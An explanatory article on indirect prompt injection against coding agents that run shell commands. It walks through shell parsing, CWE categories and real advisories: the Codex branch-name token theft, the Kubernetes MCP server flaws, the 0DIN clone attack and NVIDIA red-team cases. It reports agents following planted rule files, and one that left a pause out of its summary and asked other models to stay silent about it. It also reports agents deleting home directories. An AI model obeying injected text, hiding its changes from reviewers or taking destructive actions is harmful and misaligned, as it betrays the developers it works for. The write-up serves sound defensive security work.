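# Indirect prompt injection into AI agents that run shell commands

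## What do shells and tool-using agents do with text?

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in content that a language model will read while it works for someone else, such as a web page, a file in a code repository, a database record or a line in a log. A chatbot that follows those instructions may give its user a wrong answer, and software that can also run commands may run one that its user never asked for.

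An agent turns text into running programs through two interpreters, a language model and a shell. The model reads the task and the outside text, then writes a command. The shell, a program such as Bash, reads the command and starts other programs. Both can mishandle the same outside text, for different reasons.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop, where it calls tools, reads their results and decides what to do next. The tools belong to an ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) writes that a coding agent's reliability depends on its harness, memory and permissions as well as the model.

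The harness sends the model the user's task and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text so far. The model then reads all of that text and proposes the next call. This loop repeats until the model has no more calls to make and writes its answer.

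Suppose a user asks how many lines the files in a folder contain. The model calls a tool that lists the folder, and the harness returns the file names, which someone other than the user may have chosen. The model then generates a line-counting command that includes those names, and the harness runs it and returns the counts.

Coding agents are the most familiar agents of this kind. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) says they usually have file tools, which read and edit source files, and terminal tools, which execute shell commands in the developer's working folder. Many of these agents ask the user for approval before an action that looks dangerous. An agent can also use tools that its makers did not write, such as tools for Git operations or a maps service, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The results of those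 tools are added to the text that the model reads.

That last step is the weak point because the user's request and a stranger's file reach the model in one stream of text. A harness can label the source of each part, but the labels are also just input to the model, and nothing outside the model forces it to treat the parts differently.

### How a shell reads a line

Shells are older and much more predictable than tool-using agents. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024) specifies the order in which a shell processes its input. The shell reads a line and breaks it into tokens, which are either words or operators. It groups the tokens into commands. It then expands the words, replacing certain expressions with their values, and sets up any redirection of input and output. Finally, it runs the program named in the first word and passes it the remaining words as arguments.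 For example, `wc -l notes.txt` runs the counting program `wc` with two arguments, `-l` (count lines) and a file name.

A few characters change this reading, and they are the shell metacharacters:

- A semicolon ends one command and begins another. `echo hello; echo goodbye` runs two programs in order, and the second runs even if the first fails.
- A pipe feeds the output of one command into the next. `echo hello | wc -c` prints 6, for five letters and a line ending.
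- An angle bracket redirects. `echo hello > greeting.txt` writes the word into a file.
- Backticks run a command inside another one. The shell executes whatever stands between them and puts the output in its place, so that `` echo `date` `` prints today's date.

Single quotes turn these meanings off, so the shell treats every character between them literally. The dollar sign, backtick and backslash keep their special roles inside double quotes, where a command between backticks still runs.

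The meaning of "metacharacter" varies slightly. In GNU's Bash manual, it means only a character that separates words, which excludes the backtick. The Open Group's list of characters that a program must quote for them to be taken literally includes the backtick and the dollar sign. This wider sense is the useful one for security.

The shell looks for operators before it expands anything, so a semicolon separates two commands if it is already in the line when the shell starts reading, but not if it arrives later inside the value of a variable. The shell may still split an unquoted value at its spaces into several arguments. The damage therefore happens before the shell reads the line, when another program or a model pastes outside text into it.

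### One file name, read twice

Unix-like systems allow spaces and semicolons in file names. `notes; echo hello` is a perfectly legal name for a single file. Now let a program count that file's lines by gluing the name onto the end of a command:

```
wc -l notes; echo hello
```

This is a command string, one line of text for a shell to interpret. The shell splits the line into two commands at the operator in the middle. It runs `wc` on a file called `notes`, which may not exist, and then runs `echo`, which prints "hello". The person who named the file chose the second command, which nobody had requested.

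The same request can also take the form of an argument list, with the program name and each argument as separate items and no shell to interpret them:

```
["wc", "-l", "notes; echo hello"]
```

Here the semicolon is just a character in the third item. `wc` opens the oddly named file and counts its lines.

Most programming languages can start a program either through a shell or directly, often using functions with confusingly similar names. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, `exec()` starts a shell and `execFile()` starts the program directly. Python's *subprocess* module accepts either a string or a sequence of arguments, and its documentation generally recommends the sequence. An agent's terminal tool usually runs commands through a shell, so the model has to write a command string and put the quotes in the right places.

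### Command injection and argument injection

The error in the first version belongs to a class listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of flaw that make software vulnerable. *CWE-77* covers command injection in any command language, where a program builds a command partly from outside input and fails to neutralise characters that could change the command's meaning. Typically this also gives the attacker a new privilege. *CWE-78* is the narrower class for operating-system commands, and it includes the file name example above.

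MITRE's remedies for CWE-78 include replacing functions that take a whole command as one string with functions that take separate arguments. The benefit can be lost if the program being started is itself a shell. In one of MITRE's examples, a Java call that would normally start a single program starts the Windows command shell, which then interprets the rest of the line.

Argument injection is a related attack that needs no shell metacharacters. Programs recognise options by a leading dash, but a file name can also begin with one. If a file is named `-c`, the command `["wc", "-l", "-c"]` does not count its lines, because `wc` treats `-c` as its option to count bytes and has no file left to open. MITRE's *CWE-88* gives the example of a program that lists files with `ls` and accepts only names made of letters, digits and hyphens. This check blocks semicolons and backticks but allows a name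 that starts with a hyphen, which `ls` can treat as an option to list all the subdirectories as well.

MITRE defines CWE-88 in terms of a command string with badly separated arguments, but the `wc` example involves no command string or shell, only a program that parses its own options. The harm depends on the program. According to the description of warning category *6065* in Pyre, a checker for Python code, outside data in an argument leads to remote code execution only in specific cases, such as when particular programs receive it. A wrong count from `wc` is a nuisance, but other programs have options that write files or start further programs, so an argument list is only a partial defence.

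MITRE's notes to CWE-77 acknowledge that "command injection" is used in more than one sense. Some people use it for any attack that ends with the attacker's command running. Others, including MITRE, use it only when outside data inserts a separator into a command that is being built. MITRE suggests that when a system lets an outsider specify the entire command, the fault may be better regarded as one of authorisation. (The catalogue is not quite consistent here, since CWE-78 lists a program that passes on a whole command from outside as one of its own subtypes.) The narrow sense is the better one for agents. If a model issues `echo hello` because of an instruction on a web page, the shell parses the line correctly, and the injection occurred earlier, in the text the model read, rather than in the command.

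### Instructions in the data

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that should have no authority over it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user and types the instructions in. Most people had considered only this case when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al.) introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text where an application is likely to retrieve it, without ever interacting with the model. The text reaches the model when someone else's request causes the application to retrieve it.

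Greshake and colleagues classified indirect prompt injections by how the injected text reaches the model. An attacker can put the text on a web page for a search to retrieve, or send it, for instance in an email that an assistant will process. A user can also unknowingly copy and paste it into the model's input. They tested indirect injection on code-completion tools, applications they built themselves, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. When Bing Chat was open in the browser's sidebar, text on a page could affect the model even if the user couldn't see it. They also observed that an attacker might not need to script each step, because a model could work towards a goal from a high-level description.

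Their explanation was that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and they compared processing a retrieved prompt to executing arbitrary code. In 2023 that was mostly an analogy, with the model as the computer and English as the programming language, but it is close to literal for an agent with a terminal tool. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) assume that a successful injection against such an agent can run any code that the agent's own privileges permit. Their attacker needs to control only some of the content the agent reads, which can include file names, and does not control the user's task or need to know what it is.

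A shell can mistake data for syntax, much as a model can mistake data for instructions. MITRE draws the same parallel by classifying prompt injection (CWE-1427) as a child of command injection (CWE-77). However, a note in the CWE-1427 entry warns that indirect injection may need a different class, because its root cause may be the use of third-party text that the system should not have trusted at all.

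The parallel also does not extend to repairs. A shell's grammar is public and fixed, so a programmer can list the characters that matter and quote them, or avoid the shell altogether. Natural language has no such list, because any sentence might be an instruction. MITRE itself says that a model often has no way to tell which language in a prompt is malicious, yet in the same entry it rates input sanitising as highly effective. Its worked example explains the rating: the program expects two catalogue numbers, and the repair is to reject anything that does not look like one. That check would not work for a bug report or a README file, which an agent has to read because nobody knows in advance what is in it.

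Fixing one of these faults does not fix the other. If a model faithfully follows its user's request but omits the quotes around the filename `notes; echo hello`, the shell can run `echo hello` as a command. Even when every quote is in place, a sentence in a document can lead the model to run a command its user didn't ask for.

### The confused deputy

Neither fault would matter much if the attacker could already run commands on the machine. The harm comes from the attacker using a program's authority, a problem long known in computer security as the confused deputy. Kashyap and colleagues describe a confused deputy as a privileged program that an unprivileged party tricks into misusing its authority, and they say an agent under indirect prompt injection closely resembles one.

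An agent that runs with a developer's permissions fits the description well. Suppose an outsider can comment on a public project but has no account on the developer's computer, and the developer asks the agent to deal with the outsider's comment. Unlike the outsider, the agent can read the developer's files, use the stored credentials and reach internal services. If the comment leads the agent to run a command, the operating system checks which account the command runs under, finds the developer's, and allows it. The check has worked as designed, but it doesn't establish who came up with the command. The traces left afterwards are misleading for the same reason. MITRE notes under CWE-78 that malicious activity may appear to come from the application or its owner.

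An approval prompt lets the developer decide whether a command runs, provided that the prompt appears and the developer reads it. Without one, an outsider who injects instructions can do far more through an agent than through a conventional program, which can misuse its authority only through the operations its programmers gave it and whatever its bugs allow. A terminal tool accepts any command, so the outsider can run nearly anything the developer could have typed, unless a sandbox restricts the files, networks and credentials the agent can use.

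## How does data an agent reads get into a command?

Outside text gets into an agent's commands in four ways. Ordinary code can insert a value, such as a file name, into a command without the model choosing to (a program-inserted value). The model can copy a value into a command while doing what its user asked (a model-copied value). In the other two, injected text leads the model to do something its user did not ask for, either filling in a tool argument (a steered argument) or issuing a whole command (a steered command).

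The four involve different mistakes, so repairing one can leave the others open.

| Path | Who makes the mistake | Does it need shell metacharacters? | Does it depend on deceiving the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program-inserted value | The programmer who built the command | Yes, unless the value works as an option | No |
| Model-copied value | The model, if it writes the command string; the tool's programmer, if the model only fills in a field | Yes, unless the value works as an option | No |
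| Steered argument | The model and the tool's programmer | Yes, unless the value works as an option | Yes |
| Steered command | The model, and whoever let it run commands unchecked | No | Yes |

To tell which path an incident took, it is usually enough to check whether the model chose the text that went into the command and, if so, whether the user's task called for that tool call. If the model didn't choose the text, ordinary code inserted it.

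Research on tracking data through agents often doesn't distinguish between the ways data can pass through the model. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a source as any tool whose results may contain text that an attacker controls, such as a web search or an email reader. A sink is any tool that can affect security, such as one that executes code. Data from a source is "tainted", and so is anything the model writes if the content of that data causally contributed to it. This covers both a file name that the model copied and a command that it wrote because of an instruction on a web page. Such a broad definition suits a monitor that looks for any outside influence, but it doesn't distinguish a model that did its job from one that somebody misled.

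*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes "attribution confusion" from a "data flow violation". Attribution confusion means that an agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from malicious ones in untrusted data. A data flow violation occurs when data from one tool call ends up in the arguments of another, against the rules about where that data may go. This can happen even if every call fits the user's intent. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and the agent sends sensitive data with the report. The same kind of problem can bring harmful text into a command, as when an agent copies in a file name that contains a semicolon.

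### The branch name in Codex

The clearest public case of a program inserting a value into a command is a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user can ask Codex to change or review code in a repository on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Codex then copies ("clones") the repository into a container, an isolated environment it sets up for the job. Codex accesses the repository with a GitHub token, a short-lived credential that lets it act on the user's behalf.

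A branch is a parallel version of a repository's code, and whoever creates it chooses its name. Codex did not sanitise that name. According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, the container could execute shell commands hidden in the name while cloning the repository. The GitHub token passed through the container in plain text during the same step, so the commands could capture it.

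Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, reported the flaw to OpenAI in December 2025 and published it on 30 March 2026. In tests, the researchers extracted the token through the task's output or a network request (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds*, 2026). They also exposed a second type of GitHub token by mentioning Codex in a comment on a pull request (a proposed code change), which made Codex start a container to review the branch.

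The flaw was ordinary command injection in the software around the model, and it could have existed in any service that clones repositories for its customers. The commands ran during setup, without the model's involvement, and the branch name did not have to contain anything a model would take for an instruction. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped the commands from running.

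The attack only worked if the victim ran Codex on the malicious branch. An attacker with enough access to the repository could make that more likely by setting the branch as the default, and the researchers found a way to hide the suspicious part of the branch name in the Codex interface. One branch could affect several people, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers automated the attack against multiple users of a single repository. The automation mattered because each token expired quickly.

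OpenAI classified the flaw as critical. According to SC Media, it made initial fixes within a week of the report and finished fixing how it handled branch names in January 2026. SiliconANGLE lists better input validation and stronger shell escaping among the fixes, which address the injection itself. OpenAI also tightened controls on token exposure and limited each token's scope and lifetime, so that an attacker who found another way in would gain less.

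That precaution was reasonable, because Codex also had a flaw in how it parsed arguments for `git` commands. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes how an attacker could use the flaw to run code once the target had opened a malicious folder. Researchers reported it in June 2026, and OpenAI has issued an update for it too.

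### A Kubernetes log, step by step

An attack that steers a tool's argument works only if the model follows the injected text and the tool mishandles the resulting argument. The public advisory on CVE-2025-53355, a flaw in an MCP server called mcp-server-kubernetes, demonstrates this sequence.

Kubernetes is a system for running software in containers across many machines. It groups containers into pods and divides a cluster of machines into namespaces. Administrators control it with a command-line program called `kubectl`. The MCP server lets an agent do the same work through tools. One tool fetches a pod's log, and another "scales" a deployment, which means it changes how many copies of a program are running.

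OSV's *GHSA-gjv4-ghm7-q58q* (2025), published on 8 July 2025, gives the demonstration in full. It proceeds as follows, with a harmless stand-in for the value that the researcher used:

1. The user asks the agent for the log of one pod, and the model calls the log tool.
2. The server returns the log. Among its contents is text written for an AI assistant, which asks for a scaling operation and supplies a value for each field.
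3. The model calls the scaling tool, although the user never mentioned scaling, and fills in the fields as the log directed. Suppose the namespace field now contains `default; echo hello`.
4. The server pastes the fields into a command string and gives it to `execSync`, a Node.js function that starts a shell.
5. The shell finds a semicolon in the line and reads two commands.

With the stand-in, the shell receives this line:

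```
kubectl scale deployment test --replicas=1 --namespace=default; echo hello
```

The shell runs the `kubectl` command up to the semicolon and then runs `echo`. Nothing in the line it receives distinguishes the server's own text from the text that came from the log.

Either mistake would have been much less serious without the other. If the model had shown the user the log and stopped, the server's vulnerable code would not have run. If the server had passed its arguments as a list, as the advisory recommends, `kubectl` would have received a nonsensical namespace and no second command would have run. Even then, the model would have followed a stranger's instructions, and instructions in a log could still have led it to scale something important.

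The advisory also describes the same test without a model. A person opens MCP Inspector, a program for trying out a server's tools by hand, and types the hostile value into the namespace field, and the injected command still runs. This shows that the server is vulnerable even without a model, which explains why the flaw is officially classified as command injection, with prompt injection as one way to reach it.

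The injected command runs on the machine that hosts the MCP server, with the server's privileges. In the demonstration, the user's development program launches the server, so text logged inside a container causes a command to run outside it, on the computer of the user who asked to see the log. Version 2.5.0 fixed the flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-53355* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

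The demonstration is weak evidence about models. It shows that the sequence can happen but little about how often, because it does not identify the model or the client program or give the number of attempts. The severity score of 7.5 out of 10 partly accounts for this by rating the attack as highly complex and dependent on a user's action.

### Why the model cannot see the danger

A semicolon in the namespace is certainly odd, but nothing the model received indicated that the field would end up in a shell. An MCP server sends the model each tool's name, description and input format, without the code behind the tool.

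Tool descriptions seldom include security guidance, such as a warning about misuse. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. Only 7% of the tool descriptions contained any security guidance, and under 2% of the descriptions of individual parameters did.

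A tool's purpose is also a poor guide to whether it runs shell commands. Only 5% of those tools had running terminal commands as their main function, yet 27 of the 53 publicly reported flaws in MCP servers that Shi and colleagues gathered were command injection. The scaling tool is typical. It looks like a form with four fields, so a model may fill in a strange namespace even if it would be less likely to run a strange command.

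An approval system can rest on the same misjudgement. AISafe, a company that audits code, describes a 2026 flaw in Warp, a terminal program with a built-in agent. Warp let the agent's search tools run without asking the user, presumably because searching seems safe, but those tools pasted the search path into a shell command. An attacker who could steer the path could therefore run a command without triggering Warp's usual approval prompt. A companion flaw had the same cause but involved no model. When a developer opened a file in an external editor on Linux, Warp put the file's name into a shell command. The first flaw is a steered argument and the second a program-inserted value.

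An attacker who can influence a command's arguments does not always need shell metacharacters, because adding an option can be enough. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) describes another tool in mcp-server-kubernetes, which passed any options it received directly to `kubectl`. Someone with permission to deploy pods, but without an administrator's credentials, could plant an instruction in an application's log. If an administrator's agent read the log and followed the instruction, it would call `kubectl` with options that sent the administrator's access token to a server the attacker chose. The full attack worked on a live test cluster with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the agent. Version 3.7.0 fixed the flaw. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-39884* (2026), the same server's port-forwarding tool built a command as one string and split it at the spaces, so a value containing a space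 could add an option.

### When the tool's job is to run commands

In December 2025, five months after the scaling flaw, mcp-server-kubernetes had another advisory, CVE-2025-66404, for `exec_in_pod`, a tool that runs a command inside a pod. The tool accepted the command as either a list or a string. GCVE's *GHSA-WVXP-JP4W-W8WG* (2025) explains that Kubernetes itself takes a list and runs the program directly. But when the tool received a string, it started a shell inside the pod to interpret the string.

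The tool treated a semicolon as an ordinary character when it received a command as a list, but as a command separator when it received a string. A single string could therefore run several programs, even if a user expected the tool to run one at a time. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66404* (2025) records a moderate severity of 6.4 and a fix in version 2.9.8.

The advisory again includes a demonstration with a pod log. The user asks for the log, which contains an instruction to call `exec_in_pod`, and the model follows it. This time the log supplies the entire command, not just a value for one field of a command that the server's programmers wrote. That makes it a steered command, so the shell's treatment of metacharacters hardly matters. The list form would have broken the demonstration's command, which contained a shell operator, but an instruction to run `["echo", "hello"]` would have worked in the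 list form, because it needs no operator or shell.

The advisory covers two problems under one number. The first occurs when someone puts an outside value inside a command that was supposed to do one thing, and here the shell matters. The second occurs when outside text decides what the command is. In that case the tool has done what it was built to do, and the fault is closer to the failure of authorisation that MITRE describes in its notes on command injection. A coding agent's terminal tool always faces the second problem, because its purpose is to run whatever the model writes.

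An attacker can also steer an agent's commands with false data that doesn't pose as an instruction, because the agent has to read data to make decisions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* calls this judgment manipulation and gives the example of an agent that reviews a submitted paper. For an agent with a terminal, the equivalent might be an error message that falsely blames a missing program, leading the model to install it, which is the sensible response to such an error. Fake error reports in Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software, are one way to steer commands. A model that had learned to ignore every instruction in its data could still act on a false diagnosis, because fixing bugs involves believing error messages.

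### Copying a value without being deceived

Data can get into a command when the model copies a value into it, though this path has the least evidence behind it. The standard example is a file called `notes; echo hello`. A model that is only trying to count the file's lines can leave out the quotes around the name, which makes the shell run `echo hello` as a second command. A careful reader of the conversation would find no sign of manipulation.

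Quoting a file name correctly can also take more than adding single quotes. In `Anna's notes.txt`, the apostrophe would end the quoted part early, so the model has to apply a further rule. But the model can often avoid copying names. In `wc -l *`, the shell fills in the file names after it has looked for operators, so a semicolon in a name does no harm, though a name that starts with a dash can still act as an option. Models routinely write commands like this, which is one reason to think that copied names may be a rarer route into commands than the first example suggests.

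There appears to be no public report of an attack by this path, and no measurement of how often models quote hostile names correctly. The path is inferred from how shells and agents work, though separate parts of it have been observed.

One is in the July 2025 Kubernetes advisory, which includes a test with no pod log. The user simply asks the agent to scale a deployment and gives the hostile value as the namespace. The model copies the value into the field, the server pastes it into the command string, and the injected command runs. Nobody has deceived the model, and it has done precisely what its user asked. The only thing missing is an outsider, since the value came from the user. If the user had instead said "use the namespace in this ticket" and a stranger had written the ticket, the same copying would have made a working attack. (The model might treat a value from a ticket with more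 suspicion than one from its user. The test does not address that.)

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts a bug report of 28 November 2025 about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent had accidentally created a directory whose name was a single tilde, and when it later tried to delete that directory, it put the tilde into the command without quotes. The shell replaced the unquoted tilde with the path of the user's home directory before the deletion program received the argument. A harmless example of the difference is that `ls ~` lists the home directory, while `ls '~'` lists a directory named tilde. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents and has an interest in telling such stories, but the mechanism is clear. The agent had the right directory name and goal, but the missing quotes changed what the command meant. This was an accident rather than an injection, because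 the name came from the agent itself.

Other deletions are weaker evidence. Docker's main example is a developer who lost a home directory in December 2025 after asking Claude Code to clean up an old repository. The command included the home directory as an extra item, and Docker concedes that nobody knows why. In a case from the AI Incident Database, Google's Antigravity, another coding agent, wiped a user's whole drive instead of clearing one project's cache. The stated cause, a "path parsing error", comes from the AI's own review of its logs, and a model's explanation of its own mistakes is not reliable.

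Counts of known flaws cannot fill the gap either. Shi and colleagues found that 40 of their 53 flaws came into play when a model called a tool and filled in its arguments, and the other 13 when a server registered its tools. That count does not separate arguments the model copied in the course of its task from arguments it wrote because it followed injected instructions, and it cannot, because the same flaw in a tool is open to both. A fairly simple experiment would settle the question by giving agents ordinary tasks in folders full of awkward but harmless names and counting how often an unrequested `echo` runs.

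## How do files and repositories carry injected text?

A software repository usually has many authors, and the developer who opens it knows few of them. Some of the text comes from colleagues, some from strangers whose changes a maintainer accepted, and much of it from dependencies, the outside packages a project downloads to run. An agent working in the repository may read any of it. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, therefore treat everything from the repository or a command's output as untrusted. They trust only the user's request, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the user's private settings.

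Agents differ in how much of this text they send to the model by default. Lee and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea studied eight coding agents by intercepting the messages between each agent and its model and, where possible, reverse-engineering the agents' code. They withheld the agents' names because the vendors were still dealing with the flaws. The tests date from 2025, so the counts may not match current products.

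Their survey does not cover skill files or script output, and Bouras and colleagues' list of carriers leaves out file names. Together they give this picture:

| Carrier | Who can write to it | When the model receives it | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents, including comments | Contributors and authors of dependencies | When the agent reads the file; in three of the eight agents, also when the user views it | Only by reading the file closely |
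| File and folder names | Contributors and authors of dependencies | With every prompt in three of the eight agents; in the others, when the agent lists the folder | In a file browser, but with no notice that the model receives them |
| Rule files | Contributors, and any program that runs in the project | Automatically | One of the eight agents gave notice |
| Skill files | Contributors, and any program that runs in the project | When the user invokes the skill or the model judges it relevant | Not necessarily, since the model can load one itself |
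| Script output | Authors of the script, of its dependencies and of anything it downloads | After the agent runs the script | Often, but only once the script has run |

### Text inside files

A compiler ignores comments and a person skims them, but a model reads them along with the code. A comment containing the instruction "run `echo hello`" doesn't affect the program, but a model may treat it as a request. A model may also treat text in a README, the file that introduces a project to people, as a request. Malware checks are little help because they look for harmful code, and a README contains prose. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes such checks but still loads a poisoned README into the model's context.

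Most of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested had to call a reading tool before a file's contents reached the model. Three agents also sent the model whatever file the user was viewing, without asking, so a developer who opened a suspicious file to inspect it also exposed the model to it.

### A listing carries text from files that nobody opened

An agent needs to know what a folder contains, so its harness often gives the model a list of the names in it. Three of the eight agents always included such a list, covering every subfolder. A sentence in a file's name could therefore reach the model even if neither the user nor the agent opened the file.

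A name that carries injected text needs no semicolon, unlike `notes; echo hello`, so a filter for shell metacharacters would let it through. Names are also easy to overlook, as the branch name in Codex was.

The attacker does not have to own the main repository. Git lets a project include another project's repository as a "submodule", and Lee and colleagues added a file whose name contained the injected text to one, while the main repository was harmless. When the user gave the agent any task, the model received the file's name in a listing and issued the attacker's command. The user saw no approval prompt because this agent let the model decide which commands needed one.

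A defence can also overlook file names. Bouras and colleagues propose a system in which a model predicts, before the work starts, which permissions a task will need. To stop hostile text from influencing the prediction, they show the model the project's file names but not the files' contents. A hostile file name could still reach the model, and they left this attack out of their evaluation.

### Files that agents treat as instructions

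A rule file tells agents how to build a project, which tests to run and what style to write in. The most widely shared format is AGENTS.md, which its website describes as a README for agents. More than 60,000 open-source projects use it, according to the site. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the number of these files on GitHub grew about 70-fold between August 2025 and November 2026.

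A legitimate rule file is full of instructions, so an attacker's addition looks normal there. All eight agents in the KAIST survey added rule files from the project folder to the model's input, and only one told the user. Lee and colleagues class injection through rule files as direct prompt injection because the text joins the model's own instructions. It is still indirect by Greshake and colleagues' definition because the attacker is not the user.

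Two Linux projects now use agents' obedience to repository files for a harmless purpose, giving instructions to agents that work for other people. In AGENTS.md, NetworkManager's maintainers ask agents to put an unusual word into anything they write for the project, so that automated checks can spot machine-written contributions. The systemd maintainers use their file to ask any agent that changes the source code to add to the README a line that a person must delete before submitting the change. Churchill (2026) points out in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* that these requests depend on the same behaviour as the attack.

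Agents do not always follow rule files. Sharma finds it hard to keep agents to a project's rules, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes rule files as context that the model reads, without enforcement. Neither a project trying to prevent a dangerous action nor an attacker trying to cause one can rely on a rule file.

In Claude Code, the way an instruction file is loaded affects when its text reaches the agent and how long it stays there. Claude Code's own format is CLAUDE.md, and by default it reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. In an interactive session, it then prints the path of the AGENTS.md it has loaded, but not the file's contents. It loads rule files in subfolders when the agent first works with a file there, so a rule file inside a bundled third-party folder can be loaded in the middle of a task. The main CLAUDE.md stays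 for the whole session, and according to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, the program reads it again after condensing a long conversation. Text from an ordinary file isn't guaranteed to survive that condensing.

Some loading rules limit what a stranger's file can do. According to Claude Code's documentation, if a project's CLAUDE.md imports a file from outside the working folder, a dialog lists the file and asks for approval, because someone else may have committed the import to a shared project. Claude Code also strips most HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the model receives it. An attacker could hide text in these comments because they are invisible on a formatted web page. The model still receives them if the agent opens the file with its ordinary reading tool.

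Each skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, such as deploying a program. Claude Code loads a skill when the user invokes it or when the model selects it as relevant to the request. A hostile skill may therefore go unused for a long time, until somebody asks for a task that matches it.

### The output of scripts, and the 0DIN demonstration

Agents run tests and setup scripts, then read their output. Bouras and colleagues imagine a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests. A contributor or a compromised dependency has tampered with the test data, so the test run prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, along with a new key. If the agent puts the new key into the source code, the attacker can forge login tokens. The agent cannot tell the notice from a real one, and editing source code is part of its job.

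Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated a related attack in June 2026 for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI security. They asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running, and it went as follows:

1. The agent read the setup notes and installed the project's requirements.
2. It tried to use the program, which stopped with an error. The message explained that the project needed initialising and gave the command.
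3. The agent ran that command, which started a setup script from the repository.
4. The script fetched a value from a place outside the repository that the attacker controlled, and ran it as a command.
5. The attacker got an interactive shell under the developer's account. The developer's terminal showed two routine progress messages.

The repository contained no instructions for the model to ignore its user or hide anything. The error message was true, because the program did need that command before it would start.

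Hall and Engelbrecht do not report the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would also have run the script, but using the agent removed the pause in which a person might have read it first.

A scanner can flag the step in the script that fetched text and ran it, so their claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack goes too far. Such warnings would often be false alarms, though, because honest installers do similar things. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) says more carefully that scanners and reviewers had little to flag. No scan of the files can find the fetched command, because it was never in them. The attacker can also replace the command at any time without changing the repository, so a command that was harmless during a review may not be harmless the next day.

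Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and whatever those scripts fetch. This would help if the script then runs the same text the user saw. If it fetches the value again, the attacker can send something different.

### How much of the repository has to be hostile?

The 0DIN attack needed a hostile repository, since the attacker wrote the notes, the package and the script. Developers can reduce that risk by choosing carefully which projects to open. Several other attacks, including the one that used the submodule with the odd file name, require the attacker to control much less.

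NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack that needed only one malicious dependency. The company's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, wrote a small program that used a library they had made malicious, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. The build ran the library, which detected that it was inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md, a rule file for the agent, into the project. Codex followed the new file, added a five-minute pause to the program and left the pause out of its summary. It also added a code comment asking any other model that summarised the change not to mention the pause.

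A single outside contribution can also be enough for an attack, even if nobody accepts it. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes an attack in a test repository on users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers first opened an issue (a public bug report) that asked for a command to download and run remote code, but Cursor warned the user and refused. They then opened a pull request that added a malicious package to the project's dependencies. When the user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it fetched the proposed change and installed the packages to test it, which ran the attacker's code. This assumes that the user had let Cursor run commands without approval.

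An attacker may be able to plant a rule file without using a repository. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) describes a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. An agent started in that folder read the file and tried to install a known malicious package, but Forever's software blocked it. Nobody knows how the file got there. The company showed that a web page can save such a file without a click, and reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, but the customer's file may have come from somewhere else. Forever sells protection against this sort of attack, but the customer's case is still better evidence that real attackers use rule files than any laboratory demonstration.

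### Whose risk is an untrusted folder?

When a user starts an interactive session in a new folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Adversa AI, a security company, reported that a project's settings could start programs once the user had accepted. Anthropic declined the report on the grounds that trusting a folder means consenting to the project's whole configuration. Its security documentation also advises users to review suggested commands and to run scripts in virtual machines.

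Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there but disputes that the consent is informed, because the current dialog does not explain what the user is permitting. The research covered four command-line agents, from Anthropic, Google, Cursor and GitHub. In most cases the dialog defaulted to "yes", so users could accept by pressing Enter, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. The researchers propose ignoring the relevant settings when they come from a file inside the project, SecurityWeek reports.

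Anthropic considers itself at fault when Claude Code runs a project's code before the user has answered its request for permission. It received three reports of this between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, a settings file in a cloned repository named a command, and Claude Code ran it at startup, before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's configuration.

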